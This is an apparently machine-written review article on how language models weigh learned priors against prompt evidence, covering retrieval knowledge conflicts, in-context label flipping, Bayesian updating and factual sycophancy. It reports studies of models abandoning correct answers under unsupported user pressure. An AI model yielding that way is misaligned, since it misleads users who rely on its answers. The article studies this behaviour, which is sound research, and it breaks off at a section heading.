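# When Learned Priors Override Supplied Evidence in Language Models: Retrieval Conflicts, In-Context Learning and Sycophancy

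## What counts as a prior, as evidence and as an override

A large language model can draw an answer from what it learned in training or from the text a person or program gives it at the time. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the model sometimes follows the wrong one. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one winning entry, a redefinition of π as 462 is followed by a question that can be answered correctly only with the new value. Larger models seemed to rely more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt, which McKenzie and colleagues attributed to a "strong prior".

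Researchers have since studied three kinds of such conflict, mostly separately: documents that contradict facts the model has stored, examples that give labels an unusual meaning, and users who state false opinions. A single question can show how the three differ.

A model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra. Suppose the prompt also includes an official notice, dated after the model's training ended, that parliament has moved the capital to Sydney. The model should then answer Sydney, but it may still answer Canberra because the stored fact outweighs the notice.

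In another version, the task is to mark statements True or False, and the prompt starts with a dozen worked examples that reverse every label, so "Paris is the capital of France" is marked False and "Milan is the capital of Italy" is marked True. The next statement is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A model that follows the examples writes False, and one that keeps the ordinary meaning of the labels writes True. The examples change only what the labels mean; the prompt doesn't contradict any fact about Australia.

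Finally, suppose the prompt contains no notice or examples, and the user adds only "I believe the answer is Sydney." The user gives no support for this claim, so the model should stay with Canberra. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added similar remarks to multiple-choice questions that four frontier models had answered correctly, and the models frequently switched to the wrong option. This is factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false, unsupported claim that it would otherwise reject.

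In this kind of sycophancy, the model follows the user's opinion in the prompt over what it learned in training. The failures with the notice and the labels are the reverse, because the model relies on a stored fact or a word's usual meaning despite what the prompt says. Giving the prompt more weight would therefore improve the model's answers on the notice and the examples but worsen them on the opinion, so a fix for one failure may not help with another.

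### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a sequence, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The context is everything in the sequence when the model answers, including instructions, documents, examples, tool results and user remarks. Markers show who wrote each part, but the model processes both a government notice and a user's hunch as tokens.

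A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it computes its output. Training sets them, and they do not change while the model answers. The facts held in the weights are the model's stored knowledge, commonly called parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses that term, and calls it a context-memory conflict when the context contradicts this knowledge. A shorter term is "knowledge conflict". When a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, researchers call it in-context learning, which differs from training because the weights do not change.

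Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads in each layer move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns shares that sum to one to the earlier positions, then adds in a blend of what they hold, in proportion to those shares. The rest of the layer works on each position separately. Researchers have often thought that facts are stored in this part, though Augenstein reports that most neurons there could be removed without much change in the predictions, and suspects that attention weights hold knowledge too.

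The model's next token depends on the residual stream at the last position, so a remark earlier in the prompt can affect the answer only if attention carries it there. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of attention heads in early layers brings a user's opinion to the last token of the prompt, where it biases the subsequent retrieval of the answer. Ablating those heads, or switching them off, substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact.

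Since the output is a set of probabilities, a researcher can measure how strongly a model favours an answer as well as which one it gives. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, do this for questions with four options. They take the log-probability s of each option's letter given the whole prompt, and rescale so that the four add up to one:

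p(option) = exp(s of that option) / sum of exp(s) over all four options

For a factual question, a model's prior is what it would answer, and how strongly, before it sees the evidence in the prompt. With two rival answers, the usual measure of that strength is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is zero when the two are equally likely. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Canberra 95% and Sydney 5%, a log-odds of about 2.9. A user's remark then shifts the split to 73% and 27%, a log-odds of about 1.0. The remark has reduced the log-odds by about two thirds, but a count of changed answers would miss this because the model still answers Canberra.

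Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on examples of requests and good responses. In preference training, they make the model more likely to produce responses like those that people or a reward model (a second model that predicts people's ratings) preferred.

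Training stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens before any instruction tuning, then on about 4 billion tokens of instruction data, then on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Given those proportions, most of a model's facts must come from pretraining. The source of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, is less clear. It is usually attributed to preference training, because human raters tend to favour responses that affirm them. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three openly documented model families and found that by the end of instruction tuning it had already reached at least 92% of its level after preference training.

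### Keeping an answer and changing it

Shapira and colleagues use "in-context updating" to mean any revision of an answer because of information in the context, whoever supplied it. An update is warranted when the support available at the time of answering justifies it. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether an update is warranted and whether the model makes it.

| | Context warrants a change | Context does not warrant a change |
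|---|---|---|
| **Model changes its answer** | Warranted update: Sydney, on the strength of the official notice | Unwarranted change, and factual sycophancy if the false claim is the user's: Sydney, on the user's bare opinion |
| **Model keeps its answer** | Overriding the evidence: Canberra despite the notice, or True despite the reversed examples | Justified persistence: Canberra despite the opinion |

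Other papers use different names for the same cells. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, call the two cells in the top row "rational-updating" and "unsupported-yielding". They illustrate yielding with a model that correctly calls Brendan Canty a musician, is asked "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and changes its answer to poet. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, call the override "contextual stubbornness".

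He and colleagues also show how to distinguish the table's cells when the model is given both a user's claim and a document. Their test gives each question three different answers: the one the model gives unprompted, one that the user asserts and one that a passage in the prompt supports. Repeating the unprompted answer against the passage is stubbornness, giving the user's answer is sycophancy, and only giving the passage's answer counts as an update. A model that switches to a fourth answer has changed its answer without updating, and the table has no cell for that outcome.

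Many evaluations report a much cruder measure, the flip rate, which is the share of answers that change after a user objects. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that this counts corrections and capitulations alike. On arithmetic problems, they found that one model redid its working under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing any working. Some answers would also have changed if the model had simply been asked again, so they replay each conversation without the objection and subtract the share of answers that still change.

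Counting agreement instead of changed answers does not isolate sycophancy, because the user may be right. When a user says "I believe 18-12 = 6" and the model answers 6, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) labels this genuine agreement, as distinct from sycophantic agreement.

Evidence and pressure are harder to tell apart when they favour the same answer. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) uses the example of whether a patient should receive antibiotics. A relevant new fact may favour treatment while someone with a stake in the decision also pushes for it. If the model then recommends treatment, its answer alone does not show whether the fact or the push moved it. *BeliefScope* therefore runs four versions of the scenario, with and without the fact and with and without the push, using matched filler where either is missing. Comparing the versions shows the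 effect of each. This takes many more runs than measuring a flip rate, but it seems to be the minimum needed to sort a change into the right column of the table.

### Two senses of "prior"

The word "prior" has two uses in this literature, and they give opposite descriptions of sycophancy.

The more common use of "prior" concerns facts. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) takes it from Bayesian statistics, where the prior is the probability a model gives an outcome before seeing a piece of evidence, the posterior is the probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule determines how much the two should differ. The usual value of π, which models keep using after a prompt redefines π as 462, is a prior of this kind. Such priors are easier to override than the contest results suggested. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tests later models that write out their reasoning before answering.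 On a contest task that involved copying a sentence with its mistakes intact, every model tested did better the longer it reasoned. Results were mixed on redefinitions like the one for π, where Claude Sonnet 4 improved but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stayed about level.

The other use of "prior" concerns conduct. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" to mean how likely a base model is to behave well or badly when asked to play a given persona. They shifted this prior by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training text. This cut the rate at which base models chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. A prior in this sense is a trained tendency to act in some way, which the model has before it interacts with any particular user. A tendency to agree with users would be another example.

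Ordinary sycophancy overrides a prior in the factual sense, as when the user's remark displaced the model's stored answer, Canberra. It can also be a case of a prior overriding evidence if "prior" includes dispositions, because the model's trained tendency to agree prevailed over the information it had.

That second description is most convincing when the prompt also contains a document, because the disposition then has evidence to override. Koneru and colleagues tested such a case using the US National Climate Assessment, a synthesis of climate science by government and outside experts. Models had to judge how much confidence its authors placed in a claim, and some prompts included the authors' summary of the evidence. The user was either neutral or insisted on a different confidence level. Across 19 models, fuller evidence generally improved the answers when the user was neutral but did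 not reliably prevent reversals when the user objected.

Even here, "disposition" may be too strong a word. The user's objection is part of the context like any other text, and a model could follow it by giving it too much weight as evidence, without any tendency to agree as such. Shapira and colleagues favour this reading. In their tests, models also shifted towards the same false claim when it was attributed to a friend, a professor or a textbook, and they shifted further for the credible sources than for the user. But models shifted more for an unsupported claim from the user than for the same claim from a neutral third party, so the user's additional influence still needs explaining. Behavioural tests alone probably cannot settle whether models have a separate tendency to agree with users. Experiments that look for a shared mechanism inside the model are more directly relevant.

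### Why correctness cannot score an update

Shapira and colleagues judge an update ex ante, by the support the model had when it answered, rather than by whether the new answer is true. Suppose the notice about Sydney was an expert forgery. A model with no sign of that was still right to follow it, though its answer was false. Now suppose parliament really had moved the capital that morning, and a user who hadn't heard about the move guessed, "I believe the answer is Sydney." A model that switched because of that remark had no good reason to do so, even if its new answer was correct.

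The distinction affects which cases evaluations count as errors. Some evaluations divide sycophancy into "regressive" cases, where the model gives way to the user and switches from a right answer to a wrong one, and "progressive" cases, where it switches to a right one. Yang and colleagues score only the regressive cases, reasoning that a move to the correct answer is not clearly an error. By the ex ante standard, such a move may well be an error if the user offered only insistence.

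A user's opinion can still be evidence. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, give the example of a patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis, without being sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues go further and hold that a rational agent should treat any user's opinion as evidence. In principle, Bayes' rule determines how far that evidence should move a model. If the model gives Sydney a 5% chance of being the capital, the odds are 1 to 19. If people are twice as likely to say "Sydney" when it is the capital as when it is not, a user's remark doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a little under 10%. If an official notice is a hundred times likelier to appear when the capital really has moved, the odds become 100 to 19, or 84%. So the model should shift slightly for the remark and reverse its answer for the notice. Nobody knows these ratios in real conversations,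 so Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule to judge updates, not to describe how models work.

Researchers work around the missing ratios in different ways, each with a limitation. Botas and colleagues call a model sycophantic when its support for a claim tracks the user's apparent stance beyond what any new evidence warrants, and they screen out prompts that contain new evidence. Among the flagship models they tested in August 2026, the belief a model expressed in conversation moved between roughly zero and 28% as far as the user's did. Screening out evidence isolates the effect of the user's stance, but it means the measure doesn't cover conversations in which the user does offer evidence.

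Atwell and colleagues attribute the same opinion first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. If the model's answer moves further towards the opinion when it is the user's, they treat the difference as sycophancy. This works if the user knows no more than the third party. They also warn that an update can be right for the wrong reason. If a model normally moves too little on evidence, an added shift towards the user's view can bring its answer closer to what Bayes' rule requires.

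He and colleagues count the answer a passage supports as correct whenever the passage is in the prompt, even though they altered the passages to make that answer false. Much of the work on knowledge conflicts follows the same convention and reports a context-following rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the answer found in the context. This convention makes it easy to measure how often a model keeps its prior answer despite the context, but it also penalizes a model for rejecting a doctored passage about a well-known fact, which its user might want in ordinary use.

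Some questions have no true answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested nine models on 107 contested public issues. With no arguments in the prompt, 38.6% of model-issue pairs came out at least 95% on one side, yet written arguments moved every model's stance on many issues. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say how much a stance should move, since a user may welcome a shift on one issue and object to a shift on another. Augenstein thinks the question of when context should overwrite stored knowledge is underexplored even for facts. Shapira and colleagues are confident only that a model should reject a user's plainly false claim and accept a reliable correction. Between these extremes, they think the proper weight for a user's stated confidence or claimed expertise depends on the system's purpose and the stakes.

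## How much evidence it takes to overturn a prior

Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence can outweigh a prior. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, as the official notice and the user's remark did in the Sydney example. The logarithms of these factors add, so we can calculate how much evidence it should take to change the answer.

A sum of this kind closely fits the average behaviour of language models, but the models often depart from it when researchers test its terms separately.

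### Adding up log-odds

Let c be the hypothesis that the evidence favours, c′ its rival and x the evidence in the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after seeing x:

p(c | x) = p(c) × p(x | c) / p(x)

p(c′ | x) = p(c′) × p(x | c′) / p(x)

Here p(x | c), the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this evidence if c is true. Dividing the first line by the second removes p(x), which is the same in both. Taking logarithms then gives

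log posterior odds = log prior odds + log-likelihood ratio

For Sydney, the prior odds of 1 to 19 become log-odds of ln(1/19), or about −2.9. The notice multiplies the odds by 100, which adds ln(100), or about 4.6, for a total of about 1.7. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts log-odds L back into a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−L)) and gives the same 84% as before. The user's remark only doubles the odds, so it adds about 0.7 and leaves the total at about −2.3.

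The log-likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence add. If five users separately made that remark, the probability of Sydney would rise above 50%. It would not if one user made the remark five times, because the repetitions carry little new information.

### A formula for learning from examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues apply this sum to in-context learning in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026). In their version, c is the pattern that the examples follow, such as a reversed set of labels, and c′ is the model's usual way of answering. They assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for each label that doesn't match it. If all N examples follow the new pattern, c loses nothing and c′ loses an amount proportional to N, so the evidence for c should grow linearly with N.

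Later examples usually help less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the model's excess prediction error on the nth example shrinks as A/n^α. The sum over N examples is then roughly γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α).

They also study activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To get the vector, they average one layer's activations over prompts that end in the target behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that end in the opposite one. In their account, steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, as a change in the prior would. The whole formula is

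log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- o is the odds of c against c′ after the model has read the examples.
- m is the strength of the steering, and a is the change in log-odds per unit of strength. Without steering, m is zero.
- b is the prior log-odds, which are negative when the model starts out against c.
- N is the number of examples.
- γ sets how much the examples count.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. If α were zero, each would count the same.

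The two hypotheses are equally likely when log o is zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

For a model without steering, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover comes at 4², or 16 examples. With b = −8 it comes at 8², or 64, so doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the number of examples needed. If α were zero, the crossovers would come at 4 and 8 examples. A model can therefore need many examples to overturn its prior because the prior is strong or because each additional example shifts the log-odds only a little.

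The discount α does not follow from Bayes' rule, under which independent examples of equal value should add equal amounts of evidence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes transformers trained on an artificial task with known probabilities, where evidence did grow in proportion to the number of examples. Large pretrained models may treat successive examples as partly redundant, or they may use long prompts less well, and the formula fits either explanation.

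### Why a fixed answer can change suddenly

Because of the sigmoid, steady progress toward the new answer is hard to see in its probability. The table gives that probability for the two priors above, again with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering.

| Examples | Prior log-odds of −4 | Prior log-odds of −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% |
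| 100 | 99.8% | 88% |

With the stronger prior, the first 16 examples raise the log-odds from −8 to −4, half the distance to the crossover, but the probability reaches only 1.8%. Going from 36 to 100 examples also adds 4 to the log-odds, and it raises the probability from 12% to 88%.

The change looks even more abrupt if the model always gives its most probable answer. An evaluator who tried 10, 20 and 40 examples would see the old answer each time and might conclude that the model was ignoring the examples, even though by 40 its log-odds would have moved more than three quarters of the way to the point where the answer changes.

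### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five tasks in which the examples answer yes-or-no questions as someone with a particular personality would. They used from 0 to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples, then fitted a, b, γ and α to these averages. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at r = 0.98, averaged over the five tasks. The correlation was also 0.98 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to switch.

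Another task is closer to the conflicts discussed here. The model had to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotated the labels so that each took on another's meaning. The prior in this task is the labels' ordinary meaning. The formula again predicted the probability of the rotated label well, with r = 0.96 on held-out steering strengths. The model needed substantially more examples than in the personality tasks, possibly because the prior was stronger, each example provided weaker evidence, or both.

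These impressive correlations come from a narrow test. The held-out data were new steering strengths, and the formula was fitted using the full range of example counts. So the results don't show that the formula could predict a crossover at sixty examples from a model's behaviour on the first ten. Bigelow and colleagues also report that the formula fits averages better than raw behaviour, which limits its use for predicting when a particular prompt will change an answer.

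A good fit also doesn't single out this formula, since several curves of roughly the right shape can evidently describe the same data. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) had already derived a different Bayesian formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, with separate terms for the prior and for learning efficiency. On GPT-2 models, it was about as accurate as existing scaling laws.

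### Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

Besides producing an S-shaped curve, a model that follows Bayes' rule should give the prior its full weight, add up independent pieces of evidence, reach the same answer regardless of their order, and make each update the right size. Researchers often test these requirements with coin tosses because they can calculate the correct answer.

The early results conflicted. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Telling a base model that the coin was biased barely changed its prediction, but showing it a list of outcomes did change it. The researchers concluded that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor priors.

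The measurements also suggest a problem with the updating. In one test the coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through, and the models' predictions fitted a rule in which each new toss multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a fixed factor. The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. Even a factor of 0.91 caps the total at about 11 tosses' worth of evidence, however long the sequence. This differs from the simple sum, in which evidence accumulates steadily, but it isn't clearly a mistake, since an observer who suspected that the coin might change would also discount old tosses.

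Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a different test. A Bayesian who imagines further tosses should not, on average, change their prediction, because imagined tosses carry no information. Falck and colleagues showed models 50 real tosses, had them generate more, and looked for drift in their predictions. Most models passed when they generated 25 tosses, but failures were more common with 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues took these results to refute the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. However, the models are now old and, as they acknowledge, small errors can build up over a long generated sequence.

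Larger models can still update by the wrong amount. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 tosses of a coin, one at a time. The small models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished the coins better but often moved towards certainty when the tosses justified a moderate estimate.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, directly tested whether a model's prior keeps its full weight when the model is given new evidence. For each arithmetic problem, they measured the log-odds between a proposed answer and the true one, then measured them again after presenting the proposed answer as a tool's output or a user's statement. Under Bayes' rule, each extra unit of prior log-odds should add one unit to the second measurement. In nine models, it added between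 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, for example, a prior log-odds of −4 would contribute only −1.6.

So these models gave up their priors too easily, and more easily for a tool than for a user. Gemma-4-E4B gave its prior no weight when the answer came from a tool. Priors still affected which errors the models accepted. In 65% of trials, Gemma-4-31B adopted the wrong answer it was itself most prone to give, versus 6% for comparable wrong answers. The fit by Bigelow and colleagues could easily miss an underweighted prior, because they estimate b from the same answers that the formula is then used to explain.

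Overreaction also appears with more realistic evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built 96,000 cases from published biological data. For example, a model might have to judge whether a certain drug lowers a certain gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model reads up to 16 related results one at a time and gives a probability after each. Igoe and colleagues then compare each change in the model's log-odds with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported.

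Every model tested overreacted to the evidence. The worst was Qwen3-30B-A3B answering without written reasoning, whose updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. The best was a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained with a reward for accurate probabilities, and its updates were close to the right size.

They also tested whether a supporting result and a refuting result, shown together, move the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects, as they should. Before their reinforcement training, Qwen3's odds were off by a factor of between five and six, and the training reduced this to less than 1.3. Some models also gave more weight to earlier results, whereas those in the coin-toss study by Gupta and colleagues gave more weight to recent ones.

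These tests don't show that models generally give evidence too little weight or too much. The same model may discount its prior when a calculator reports a number and underuse a long list of tosses. If so, b and γ describe a model on one task with one kind of evidence, and a value fitted on label-flipping examples may be a poor guide to how the model handles retrieved documents.

### The same answer with different weight behind it

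These studies all look at predictions, but two identical predictions can take different amounts of evidence to change. Suppose one coin has landed heads once in two tosses and another 20 times in 40. An observer who started with no view about either coin gives both a 50% chance of heads. One more head from each coin raises the first estimate to 60% but the second to only about 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. They tested nine open-weight models of 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed the outcomes of 64 coin tosses in order, and others gave only the totals for heads and tails. An ideal observer would treat these as the same evidence. The researchers then added 16 new tosses, either 25% or 75%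 of them heads, and asked for an estimate.

Let π be the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new tosses. Li and colleagues fit the line

estimate after the new tosses = c + a·π + S·κ

The slope a is how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, S is how strongly the new tosses affect it, and c is a constant. With m new tosses, the weight of the old evidence is

w = m·a/S

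The m and a in this equation are unrelated to steering. For an ideal observer with no initial view, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w = 16 × 64/16 = 64. A model with a = 0.5 and S = 0.4 would have a weight of 20, so it would be treating the 64 old tosses as if there had been only 20. Because w is a ratio, it isn't distorted when a model pulls all its estimates towards 50%.

The nine models weighted the 64 tosses as if there had been 20 to 53 of them when the prompt listed each toss, and 9 to 151 when it gave the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen3.5-397B weighted the same totals as 9 tosses when Li and colleagues asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, and as 25 when they asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

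In a more direct comparison that doesn't depend on the fitted line, Li and colleagues picked lists and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate in six of the models, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In a fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after a list as after a summary, and in the sixth it moved about as far after either. Replacing a long conversation with a summary may therefore preserve a model's current answer but change how easily new evidence shifts it.

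The errors nearly disappeared when models reasoned in writing. Three of the open-weight models wrote down the old totals, added the new tosses and answered from the sum. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a list or a summary. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both forms a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning step cannot be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

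Li and colleagues also found that steering does not always act like a change to the prior. When they added a steering vector to Llama-3.1-8B once, at the end of the listed tosses, the model made the intended prediction. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained, compared with 42% for a prediction based on real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the effect, so the new evidence must have weakened it. Steering applied throughout does act as the constant shift in the formula by Bigelow and colleagues. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has a partly different architecture, the effect of even a single addition persisted.

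### What the formula leaves open about the computation

The terms b and γN^(1−α) suggest that a model stores a prior and keeps a running total of the evidence. Li and colleagues propose instead that a model keeps no such total but makes a new estimate each time it answers, using the text it can attend to, and holds the belief only as strongly as that rereading supports. That would explain why the form of the evidence and the wording of the question matter so much, and why writing down the counts helps. On this account, γN^(1−α) measures how much a model gets from rereading N examples. However, their evidence is mostly behavioural, and they have not traced the process through the model's components.

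Work on graphs suggests that more than one process can produce the same curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words generated by moving at random between neighbours on a hidden graph, either a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 words. The model had to predict a valid next word. It could do this by inferring the shape of the graph or by using induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

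Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a version of the formula in which the prior is lower for graphs that take more information to describe. The grid, which has more connections than the ring, got a lower prior in the fit, but two graphs are too few to establish that complexity was the reason. Their experiments on the model's activations are more informative. When the prompt mixed walks from both graphs, the activations represented the two shapes separately, which one would not expect from simple copying. When they replaced activations in late layers with those from a prompt about the other graph, the preference for that graph transferred almost completely. But the effect was weaker or came later for connections absent from the prompt, which suggests that copying also contributed. They conclude that both processes operate together. The formula fits the combined output of the two processes without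 separating them.

Some models may nevertheless represent the terms of Bayes' rule. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to imitate Bayesian answers with one trained on the true answers. The Bayesian-trained model encoded quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and partly relied on them when making recommendations. Transferring those internal beliefs to the other model also transferred part of the Bayesian-trained model's advantage. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to examine and alter the models' internal states because behaviour alone could not show why the two differed.

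Li and colleagues did not measure how many observations a fact learned in training is worth. They created every belief they measured through the prompt or by altering activations, whereas a stored fact, such as Canberra being Australia's capital, has no list of observations in the prompt for the model to reread. Bigelow and colleagues did study priors from training, but only against examples that all favoured the same new pattern. A retrieved document differs from such examples because one sentence in it may be enough to justify a new answer.

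## When a stored fact beats a retrieved document

Developers often rely on a single passage to correct a model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can answer from newer or more specialised information than its training data contains. This fails if the model instead answers from a stored fact that the document contradicts.

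Early experiments found that models often kept a stored fact when a retrieved document contradicted it. Later experiments, with newer models and better-written passages, found that models usually follow a lone document, even a false one. Models still favor the stored fact in some conditions, such as when the passage is implausible or the model has already given its own answer.

### How a conflict benchmark works

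To build a conflict benchmark, researchers find out what a model answers unaided, write a passage that supports a different answer, and count how often the model gives each one. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated the passage writing in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions paired with a passage containing the answer, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same kind, such as one place for another. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

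Longpre and colleagues counted how often the model gave the original answer, the substitute or something else. From these counts they calculated a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its memorization ratio is 20/70, or 29%, but its context-following rate is only 50%. The memorization ratio can be low even when many answers match neither source, because it excludes those answers.

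The experiments used T5, an early Google language model, further trained to answer questions. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on questions about news stories, it gave the original up to 75% of the time. On questions similar to those in the training set, the memorization ratio rose with model size, from under 15% for a version with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

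Much of this reliance on stored facts probably came from the extra training. In one comparison, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in the training set. The selection of questions also matters, because Longpre and colleagues kept those that the model answered correctly with the original passage in view, and it may have read some of the answers from the passage without having stored them.

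Models also kept their stored answers more often when they were trained with less relevant passages, presumably because they had learned that passages were unreliable. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a system trained to read many passages at once had a memorization ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a set of trivia questions.

### Coherent and incoherent passages

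Replacing a name in a passage can make the passage internally inconsistent. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence altered to say that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. After reading this sentence, ChatGPT still answered that the capital was Washington, D.C.

Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write the contradicting passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models a question and had it explain the background to its answer. They then picked a different answer for ChatGPT's passage to support, and used a separate model to check that the passage did support it. They also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when given its own explanation, since it evidently had no firm answer to contradict. In the test, the model chose between its original answer, the new one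 and "uncertain".

The models often kept their own answers when given the swapped passages but mostly followed the fluent ones. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model resisted a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that did not contradict the model's answer strongly enough.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, sums up the papers by Longpre and colleagues and Xie and colleagues as a contrast between models that kept their stored answer about 47% of the time and models that followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre and colleagues, however, report rates that vary widely with the training set and model size. The 96% matches one result from Xie and colleagues, in which ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% when given two contradicting passages about facts from Wikidata, a public database.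 Across all eight models, the ratio on these questions ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, it reached 45% for one small model.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested coherence on a larger scale, with 31 open models. Its basic prompt states a falsehood, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asks for the capital. Replacing that one sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the probability of the false answer in every model. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

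Coherence may not explain all of that increase. Fouilhé and colleagues also kept the single false sentence and inserted unrelated text about plant cells between it and the question. With 128 tokens of this filler, the share of false answers from Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, rose from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points. The wording of the question mattered even more. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of stored answers by 95 points. A context-following rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor predictor of the same model's rate with another.

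### Which mistake is more common

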